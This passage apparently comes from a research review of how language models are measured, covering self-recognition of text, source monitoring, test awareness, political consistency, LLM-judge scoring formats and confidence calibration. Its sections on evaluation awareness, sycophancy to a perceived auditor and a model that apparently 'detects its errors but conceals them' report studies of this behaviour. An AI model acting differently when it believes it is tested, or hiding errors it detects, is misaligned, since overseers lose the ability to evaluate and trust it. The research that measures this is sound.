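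In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of asking a model to identify its own writing. In the single-text version, they told the model that half the texts were its own and scored the answers so that always saying no would earn 50%. In the paired version, the model saw two responses to the same prompt and picked its own. The paired version gave a higher median accuracy but a wider spread of results.

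Any forced choice has a statistical advantage over a yes/no question, and this accounts for part of the difference. A pair of texts on the same topic also cancels the topic's effect. Suppose a model's own texts produce on average 1.35 more units of evidence than other texts, with a spread of 1, and the topic adds further variation, also with a spread of 1. With the best threshold, the model judges Φ(0.675/√2) = 68% of single texts correctly. In pairs, accuracy rises to Φ(1.35/√2) = 83%.

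Pairs also make it easier for a model to take a shortcut and pick the better text as its own. St. Amand and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly against weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. When the researchers asked which text was better instead of which was the model's own, the results explained 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition accuracy for pairs and 4% to 75% for single texts. Quality does not fully explain recognition, however, because the fitted accuracy against opponents of equal strength was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations with pairs and 19 of 23 with single texts.

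Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, argue that models distinguish their own texts internally but lose the information when they turn activations into words. Qwen3-8B averaged 39% accuracy on single texts. The team used labelled examples to find directions in its activations that separate its texts from others. They then edited the activations to produce the matching answer, which raised accuracy to 83%. This shows that the activations contain enough information to identify the author, but, as with the probes in Laubrock's authorship test, it doesn't show that the model itself had identified the author. Information loss at the output also can't explain why pairs are easier, because a model uses the same output layer to choose between two texts.

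### Who supplied the word?

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell where a word came from. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, then said whether the word was external or its own. In the first experiment, all six models identified every word they had made up as their own, probably because each word was still visible in the conversation, but accuracy on external words varied widely.

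If a hit means calling a made-up word one's own, the hit rate is 100%, and d′ is infinite because z(1) is infinite. A common fix counts 72 hits out of 72 as 71.5, which gives z(H) = 2.46 for every model. The two measures then become

d′ = 2.46 − z(F)

c = −½ (2.46 + z(F)) = ½ d′ − 2.46

Both now depend only on the false-alarm rate *F*, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. Applying these formulas to two of the results gives:

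| Model and condition | External words judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, everything in one turn | 94.4% | 4.05 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B, one step per turn | 47.9% | 2.41 | −1.26 |

Llama may be better at telling the sources apart, or Gemma may be more willing to claim a word. If Gemma had Llama's d′ of 4.05, its true hit rate would be 99.998%, while Llama's would be 99.3%. Both rates would usually produce 72 hits out of 72, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Ranjan and colleagues therefore treat d′ in this experiment as a measure of response bias. A harder test that produced some misses would distinguish them.

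The second experiment was harder because the models had to complete all the word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, accuracy fell to 38% for made-up words and was 76% for external ones. This gap mainly reflects a tendency to answer "external" rather than better memory for external words, since d′ was close to zero for most models. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter version. Feedback lowered Gemma 3 12B's d′ to −0.95, so it often had the two sources the wrong way round.

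### Is this a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 37 open models, using 500 chat transcripts from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in the 2025 study.

Tests often have a recognisable format, such as multiple-choice questions. Nayan and colleagues therefore also used prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. On these prompts, the best AUROC dropped to 0.62, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Gemma-2-9B was over 90% accurate on tests in benchmark format but almost always wrong about ordinary requests in that format, so it had mostly been detecting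 the format.

Probes can make the same mistake. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that a standard probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests. After training on examples that separated format from purpose, it mislabelled only 7.2%, so the models' activations contained information about a prompt's purpose. Nayan and colleagues report that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded questions, even though the rewording made some models' answers much worse. However, rewording a question is an easier challenge for a probe than changing its format.

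Across models, the results of the probes, the transcript test and the test with separated formats were essentially unrelated. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's six measures was significant: models that were better at spotting tests in the transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed. Telling models a situation was real lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 12%, and telling them a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13%. Since opposite messages had nearly the same effect, the models may have become more cautious without forming any belief about whether they were being tested.

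Researchers can also count how often a model says it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, according to which the model said so in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. This count can't show whether the model recognised a test in the other 91%.

### No attitude, or one that is badly measured?

When a model's answers change with the format, the model may have no stable attitude, or it may have one that the formats distort. Averaging over many wordings can't by itself show which is true, because even random answers have a stable average given enough samples. If the model does have a stable attitude, the average, corrected for format effects, should also predict its answers to new questions, its answers in a new format, and its behaviour.

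Language models' reports of human personality traits mostly don't survive a change of format. When Meyer and colleagues balanced forward and reversed items, a model's answer to one item barely predicted its answer to another on the same trait. They note that the questionnaires may be at fault, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" may not apply to a system without a body.

Political positions are more consistent, at least after post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scored liberal answers to 46 survey questions as −1 and conservative ones as +1, then calculated the variance. An even split gives a variance of 1, while 41 liberal and 5 conservative answers give 0.39. Base models had variances close to 1, and every instruction-tuned version was about as consistent as a strong partisan. A bias towards yes would not produce this consistency if yes were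 the liberal answer to about half of the questions. Röttger and colleagues also found that models took the same side on some propositions regardless of how the team asked, but not on others, so a model may have a stable position on abortion, for example, but not on trade.

Models also differ in how consistently they answer across languages. When Barmettler put each referendum in four languages, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four 98% of the time, and Mistral Large only 50%. Mistral's votes are hard to interpret as a political position because they changed so often with the language.

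An attitude could also vary predictably with the audience. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on all three questionnaires, but their answers shifted considerably when the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican. If a model always adapts this way, no single score describes its politics, but researchers can still measure and predict how it will answer a given kind of user.

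Behaviour is the most useful check on a self-report, provided the self-report doesn't influence it. A model that has just described itself as cautious may choose the cautious option because that matches its description. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends asking for the self-report and observing the behaviour in separate sessions. It also recommends asking about the specific behaviour instead of broad personality traits.

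## Does the scoring format change what an LLM judge reports?

Many of the results so far depend on an LLM judge, which decided whether an oracle's answer was vague, whether a model had claimed to detect an injection, or which side a reply took. A judge is itself a language model answering a question, so researchers have to choose an answer format for it too. Four are common:

- a binary verdict, such as ACCEPT or REJECT
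- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison, in which the judge sees two texts and picks the better one

### The same answers in five formats

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scoring format matters when a judge selects training data in *The Format is the Filter*. They had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt, in five formats. In three formats, the judge scored each answer by itself. In the fourth, it compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt, and in the fifth, it compared every pair of answers to a prompt.

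The table gives the range across the three judges for the formats that score one answer at a time. The last column shows how often the selected answer was one that GPT-4 had also rated best. Random selection would pick such an answer for 36% of prompts.

| Format | Two random answers tie | Equally used levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Selects a best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
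| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The number of equally used levels is one divided by the chance that two random answers get the same score. If that chance is one in seven, the scale separates answers only as well as seven equally used scores would. By a second measure, which gives rare scores more weight, the 0–100 scale has 9 to 12 such levels. By either measure, it has two to three times as many as the 1–5 scale, although it has twenty times as many possible scores. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 70% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65.

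A tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance. With binary verdicts, this happened for more than three quarters of the prompts, partly because a scale with two values must produce a tie at least half the time. Ties were also common because Gondara and colleagues used only the written verdict. They point out that using the probabilities of the answer words would have made even a binary verdict nearly continuous.

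### Why one correlation ranked binary verdicts first

To compare the judges' scores with GPT-4's, Gondara and colleagues used two versions of Kendall's τ, a correlation that looks at pairs of answers. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *N* the number of all pairs. Then

τ_a = (C − D) / N

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − judge's ties)(N − reference's ties))

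Suppose the reference order is a, b, c, and a binary judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge has two pairs right and one tied, so τ_a = 2/3 and τ_b = 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. Anyone who uses these verdicts to pick the best answer must choose between a and b at random. This gives either the reference order (τ = 1) or b, a, c (τ = 1/3). The average is 2/3, so τ_a correctly predicts how well the selection will work. τ_b is higher because it takes the judge's ties out of the denominator, so a judge can score higher by leaving difficult pairs tied.

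Binary scoring was the best of the five formats by τ_b for two of the three judges and second best for the other. But it was the worst for DeepSeek and Qwen by both τ_a and the share of best answers selected, and for Nemotron only the two comparison formats did worse on those measures. τ_b is still useful, for instance when a researcher wants to know whether the distinctions a judge does make are right.

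### No detectable difference after training

The team then fine-tuned 66 copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on data that DeepSeek had selected using each format, on random selections, on the longest answers and on the whole pool. Four other judges compared the trained models' answers to 300 new prompts with highly rated reference answers. Models trained on selected data did better than those trained on random data. When half the prompts were kept, for instance, models trained on data selected by 1–5 ratings won on 5 to 11 more prompts per hundred, depending on the judge. But no format beat another under more than one of the four judges.

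The formats may still differ in quality. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 5 prompts in a hundred, and it doesn't rule out differences of 6 to 11. Models trained on binary selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 combinations of judge and amount of data. The four judges graded the same trained models, so these 12 results aren't independent, but a small disadvantage for binary is plausible.

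The selected data also differed greatly between formats. At the strictest setting, two formats shared, on average, only 2% of their combined selections. Many different selections therefore seem good enough for training, which would hide differences in score quality. Those differences would still affect an auditor who relies on individual verdicts.

### The numbers and labels on the scale

Renumbering a scale can also change the scores. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale written four ways. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings.

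| Scale | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | .384 | .245 | .452 |
| 1 to 5 | .309 | .370 | .468 |
| 2 to 6 | .257 | .355 | .313 |
| 3 to 7 | .426 | .349 | .336 |

One cause is that models are biased towards particular scores. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models tended to answer 4 and the smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2. Since models from the same family share these biases, Fujinuma subtracted a small same-family model's weighted log probability from the judge's before choosing the score. This raised the average correlation of Qwen2.5-14B from .392 to .438, though it requires running a second model and using some labelled data to set the weight.

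The scoring instructions can have similar effects. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the answers fixed and changed the prompt. On one benchmark, GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores when the prompt described the scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, and 18% when letters replaced the numbers. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46% and 31%. Most of these changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points among the scores that changed.

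Adding a reference answer labelled "score 5" changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores. Those changes can't all be bias, because the reference answer also shows the judge what a good answer contains.

### Comparing two texts

An LLM judge that compares two answers doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but irrelevant differences between the answers can determine which one it prefers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The judge then ranked the rewritten answer first in about 35% of comparisons. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order reversed in only about 9% of cases.

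Some of this robustness may come from the coarse scale, which hides small differences of every kind. When both answers followed all of their formatting instructions, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs. Comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although "tie" was a permitted answer. But coarseness can't fully explain the robustness. When one answer broke an instruction and sounded assertive, separate scores still ranked the better answer first about as often as before, while comparisons became much less accurate.

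Irrelevant features other than style also influence judges. Most of the comparison judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Fairness or Fluency?* favoured answers in English, and many judges favour an answer because of its position.

Gondara and colleagues measured position bias by having each judge compare the same two answers in both orders. Verdicts ranged from +2 (the answer shown first is much better) to −2 (the answer shown second is much better). As with reversed questionnaire items, averaging the two verdicts cancels the judge's real preference between the answers and leaves the position bias. The bias was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which favoured the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured the first. Yet Qwen's verdict was a tie 99.6% of the time when it compared an answer with itself, so this simpler check can miss a bias that appears when the answers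 differ.

Position bias also distorted the tournament's results, because the team ran each pair in only one order, with the earlier-listed answer first. Among four answers, Nemotron picked the first-listed one for 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek picked the last-listed one for 44.6%. Without position bias, both figures should be about 25%. The tournament's low agreement with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence against comparisons that balance the order.

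Better judges have less of this bias but still have some. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Taking a majority vote among several runs of the same judge didn't solve the problem, because the votes were not independent. If votes correlate at *r*, then *n* votes carry as much information as

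n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation was about 0.95 for juries of Qwen3 models, which makes five votes worth 1.04, and about 0.7 for MiniMax, which makes them worth 1.3.

### When comparison only moves the threshold

Comparisons can look better than single ratings simply because of where their scores fall on the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess conference papers from their abstracts, either by rating each paper from 1 to 10 or by comparing papers in pairs. They converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise with each win, and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10.

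On a sample of 232 papers, the two methods matched the human reviewers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.42 for single ratings and 0.41 for Elo. But when Huang and Zhou accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, using single ratings led them to reject only 4% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6, while using Elo led them to reject 66%. Almost all of the single ratings lay between 6 and 8, including a 7 for a paper that all three reviewers had given a 1.

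Huang and Zhou then assessed all 11,513 papers and set each method's cut-off to reject 59.5% of them, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. The table shows each method's agreement with the reviewers beyond chance (Cohen's κ).

| Method | Cut-off at 6 | Cut-off matched to the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo from comparisons | 0.076 | 0.079 |

Once the cut-offs matched, comparisons lost their advantage and single ratings did slightly better. Single ratings also needed only 3 calls per paper instead of 12.5. In signal detection terms, the single ratings had a poor criterion but were at least as sensitive as the comparisons.

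An auditor can make this adjustment only with a good estimate of how many cases should fail. Even with the adjustment, neither method reviewed papers well, since rejecting every paper would still have been more accurate. The result also comes mainly from one small model. With two other models and the smaller sample, different methods did best.

### Judges that pass bad answers

A lenient binary judge can seem accurate if most of the answers it grades are good. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

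About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If the evidence for valid and invalid feedback is equally spread out, Gemini's d′ is 1.07, compared with 1.08 for the judge in the calculation above. Its higher rejection rate may therefore reflect only a stricter threshold.

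A majority vote among the 14 judges rejected 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid raised this to 31%, while 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall pass rate. The formula comes from medical testing, where "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′. For a judge, it is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The observed pass rate combines good answers that the judge passes and bad answers that it passes by mistake:

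observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of answers. The true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46. The judge overstates the true rate when fewer than about 86% of answers are good, and understates it when more are.

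The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimates too. If the 60% comes from 1,000 answers, and the error rates come from 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by humans, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 37% to 55%. Almost two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so labelling more bad answers would narrow the interval the most.

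The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with human graders. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that at an agreement of 0.90, tests on uncorrected scores still found too many differences that didn't exist, and on most measures the problem went away only above 0.99. Even a small bias can look statistically significant if the judge grades enough answers.

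The correction assumes that the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also states. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero, and if the sum is only slightly higher, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. The lenient judge in the feedback example would pass 94.4% of answers, which the formula correctly turns into 92.5%. But if the researcher estimated the judge's sensitivity as 0.98 instead of 0.96, the result would be 84%, and at 0.94 it would be 102%.

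The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same for the labelled set as for the set under test, though the share of good answers may differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known solutions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

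| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with labelled answers from each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Gemma did better than Qwen in biology, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, much further from the truth than the raw verdicts. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones in this subject. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen.

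The last row uses a different method, PPI++. It starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them by a weighted difference between the judge's pass rates on the labelled answers and on all answers. The weight shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a poor judge the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology, its estimate of the difference was in the right direction but still too large.

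Even when the correction works, it applies only to the overall rate and can't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

### Grading introspection and oracle answers

An open question doesn't give the tested model a list of options or a yes/no threshold. But if a judge then decides whether each answer is right, that judge usually has its own threshold, and its errors become part of the measured result.

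Suppose an oracle correctly describes a model's state in 20% of its open answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The observed score will be 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 43%. If the same oracle scores 40% on multiple-choice questions, which a simple script can grade, the open format will appear slightly better although its true score is half as high. The judge also shrinks differences between oracles. If a second oracle is right in 40% of its open answers, it will score 56%, so a true difference of 20 points will appear to be 13.

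False passes matter most when the ability is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether comments by different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. A judge with those error rates grading introspection reports would pass 3.2% of answers even if none were successes. An observed rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 2%.

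Control trials only partly test the judge. Lindsey's judge found no claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection, so it made few false passes there. But answers in control trials are often a plain "no", while an injection can produce a confused answer that mentions the concept without claiming to detect it. Such answers are harder to grade, so the judge's error rate may be higher for them, as it was for Gemma's answers in biology. The labelled sample should therefore also include answers from trials with an injection.

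The test sample also has to be large enough to estimate the judge's error rate precisely. The judge that Jo used for the car-wash answers agreed with human labels on 62 of 64 test cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 11%.

Judges are more reliable when they have a reference answer to match. An injection experiment can supply one because the researcher knows which concept was injected. The reference must not make the judge more lenient in one condition than in the other. In control trials, the researcher can give the judge a randomly chosen concept as the right answer, so that it has the same task and the same chance of a false match. An oracle's explanation of why a model reconsidered has no such reference, so the researcher needs human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong.

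## Which confidence reports can be trusted?

When nobody can check an answer, a user has to rely on the model's confidence in it. Researchers measure confidence in four main ways.

| Readout | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | "90%" |
| Probability of fixed labels | How strongly the model favours one listed verdict over the others | "True" .72, "False" .28 |
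| Probability of the answer | How likely the model was to write exactly these words at this point | "Paris" .55 |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives an answer with the same meaning | 8 of 10 answers mean Paris |

"Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability, but they count as the same answer when researchers measure agreement.

Good confidence reports are calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time and assigns 40% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a second model with the same accuracy assigns 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.52. The second model, though overconfident, is more useful to anyone who has a few labelled examples, because they can learn to accept only the answers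 marked 90%.

Many studies report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. The score reflects both properties, but a poor score may not show which one is responsible. In this example, the model that always says 40% scores better, at 0.24 against 0.39.

### Visible options and "none of the above"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the answer options with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

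That result depended on the format. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because the models chose that option too rarely. The models were better at choosing among concrete options than at rejecting all of them.

For open questions, the model wrote an answer and then classified it as true or false. The probability it assigned to "True", known as P(True), was poorly calibrated without worked examples and usually stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped on short questions.

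Models trained with human feedback looked badly overconfident, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, the division turns a 95% probability into 76% and a 60% probability into 54%. The probabilities stay in the same order, so in these models the training had mostly distorted their scale.

### What post-training changes

The same pattern appears in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. The table gives calibration errors averaged over the six models.

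| Readout | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option letter | .06 | .19 | .22 |
| P(True) | .10 | .27 | .29 |
| Written label, "very low" to "very high" | .34 | .45 | .50 |
| Written percentage | .39 | .55 | .61 |

Post-training made every readout worse, and the chat format usually made them slightly worse still. The last three rows are not directly comparable with the first, because the team produced them by asking about all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. The written percentages were not much better than saying 100% every time, which would give an error of .75 in those rows.

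Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, suggest why base models start out calibrated. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce its prediction error in training, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. The argument works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

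Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time, even when that answer is uncertain. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while a model that always answers A is right in 60%. Training therefore favours always answering A, at which point the model's samples agree 100% of the time but are right only 60% of the time.

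The experiments mostly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, a version trained only to imitate example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further on human preferences did not.

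Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on maths, as the theory predicts, because a model can't tell what its answer will be before it has done the working. But base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the samples gave other answers.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) reports that agreement among sampled answers still did better than written confidence across five current commercial models on three sets of open questions. The paper also proposes choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring agreement with another, because using the same samples for both lets luck inflate the figure. For example, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one among three samples will have an average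 share of 75%, although its true share is 50%.

### Who gave the answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When they placed the same answer in the model's own turn rather than in the user's message, confidence was higher by 16 points with P(True), 18 with written percentages and 27 with written labels. The effect also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU and in GPT-5.2.

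One recommended method is to present the model's answer as the user's, which lowered the calibration error by 10, 18 and 26 points. But for the two written formats, the error fell by almost the same amount as the average confidence. Since three quarters of the answers were wrong, lowering every confidence score would have the same effect. The method reduces overconfidence, but these figures don't show that it helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

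### The same questions with and without options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models 4,326 factual questions, once in open form and once with four options, and had them state their confidence. Calibration was much better with options. The last column is the accuracy plus the calibration error, the highest average confidence the model can have stated.

| Model and format | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
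|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open | 35% | .45 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, options | 73% | .04 | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, open | 20% | .61 | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, options | 65% | .17 | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, open | 5% | .81 | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, options | 44% | .36 | 80% |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. These models were overconfident at most levels, so their average stated confidence was probably about 80% both with and without answer options. The options raised accuracy towards that figure but hardly changed confidence, so GPT-4o's calibration error of .04 is weak evidence that its confidence reflected how likely it was to be right.

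These models are now old, but written confidence is still unreliable in newer ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a model that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right.

The best way to ask a model for its confidence may depend on the answer format. In *CritiCal* (2025), models were better calibrated on open-ended questions when the prompt asked how uncertain the question was, and on multiple-choice questions when it asked how confident they were in their answer.

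### One answer, two probabilities

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text that comes before the answer, even though it seems more objective than a written number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, across 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions.

| Readout | Average confidence in the answer | AUROC |
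|---|---|---|
| Probability after the bare question | .15 | .57 |
| Probability after the prompt that produced the answer | .73 | .76 |
| Written number | – | .70 |

The confidence number a model writes seems to be the better guide after the bare question, while the probability of its answer seems better after the original prompt. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt raised the probability's AUROC in all 20 combinations, so it changed how the probabilities ranked the answers as well as their scale. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and asking for a confidence number added little.

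With lettered options, the choice of prompt mattered much less for four of the five models, probably because a letter leaves no doubt about how to word the answer. When a model scores its own answer to an open question, Kim and Kang recommend reading the probability under the prompt that produced the answer.

When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models' written confidence was only 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 22% of pairs, it was lower for the correct answer. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted spelling of the right answer with another changed confidence by 11 points.

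The reliability of confidence reports also depends on the language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), written and probability-based confidence were about equally well calibrated on English multiple-choice questions. In African languages, written confidence had a calibration error of .56, compared with .43 for probability-based confidence. Written confidence was worse at ranking answers in both English and the African languages.

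### Signals of error inside the model

If a model's activations predict its mistakes better than its written confidence does, the problem may lie in how it reports its confidence. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve maths problems step by step. Using 100 problems, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a solution was wrong, based on the activations at its end. The table shows how well each readout separated Qwen2.5-3B's right solutions from its wrong ones on 200 other problems.

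| Readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | .95 |
| Agreement among five samples | .82 |
| P(True) | .72 |
| Probability of the written solution | .68 |
| Written confidence | .67 |

The model rated its correct solutions 4.87 out of 5 on average and its wrong ones 4.55. A probe on the first step alone reached an AUROC of .79, compared with .59 for a classifier that counted words in that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors but conceals them.

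The results across models are less clear. On new problems, the probe scored .74 for Qwen2.5-7B and .81 for Llama 3.1 8B. It scored highest, .98, for a 72-billion-parameter model, but only in cross-validation on the training problems. That model solved just 33% of the problems, against 62% for the 7B model. Some of its solutions may have failed because they were cut off or badly formatted, which a probe at the last token could easily detect. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, the full-solution score was .80 in a smaller test.

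The probe may also detect hard problems more than wrong solutions. When it was used to choose among twelve solutions to the same problem, the chosen solution was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the twelve solutions was right for 88% of the problems. If the probe could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem as well as it does across different problems, it should have done much better. In a direct comparison, wrong solutions did get higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, but the difference was moderate for the 3B model and very small for a 14B one.

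So "I often get this problem wrong" describes the signal better than "this step is wrong". A model's report of this would still be useful.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of estimate before the model begins to answer, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of correct answers. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked to rate a question without solving it.

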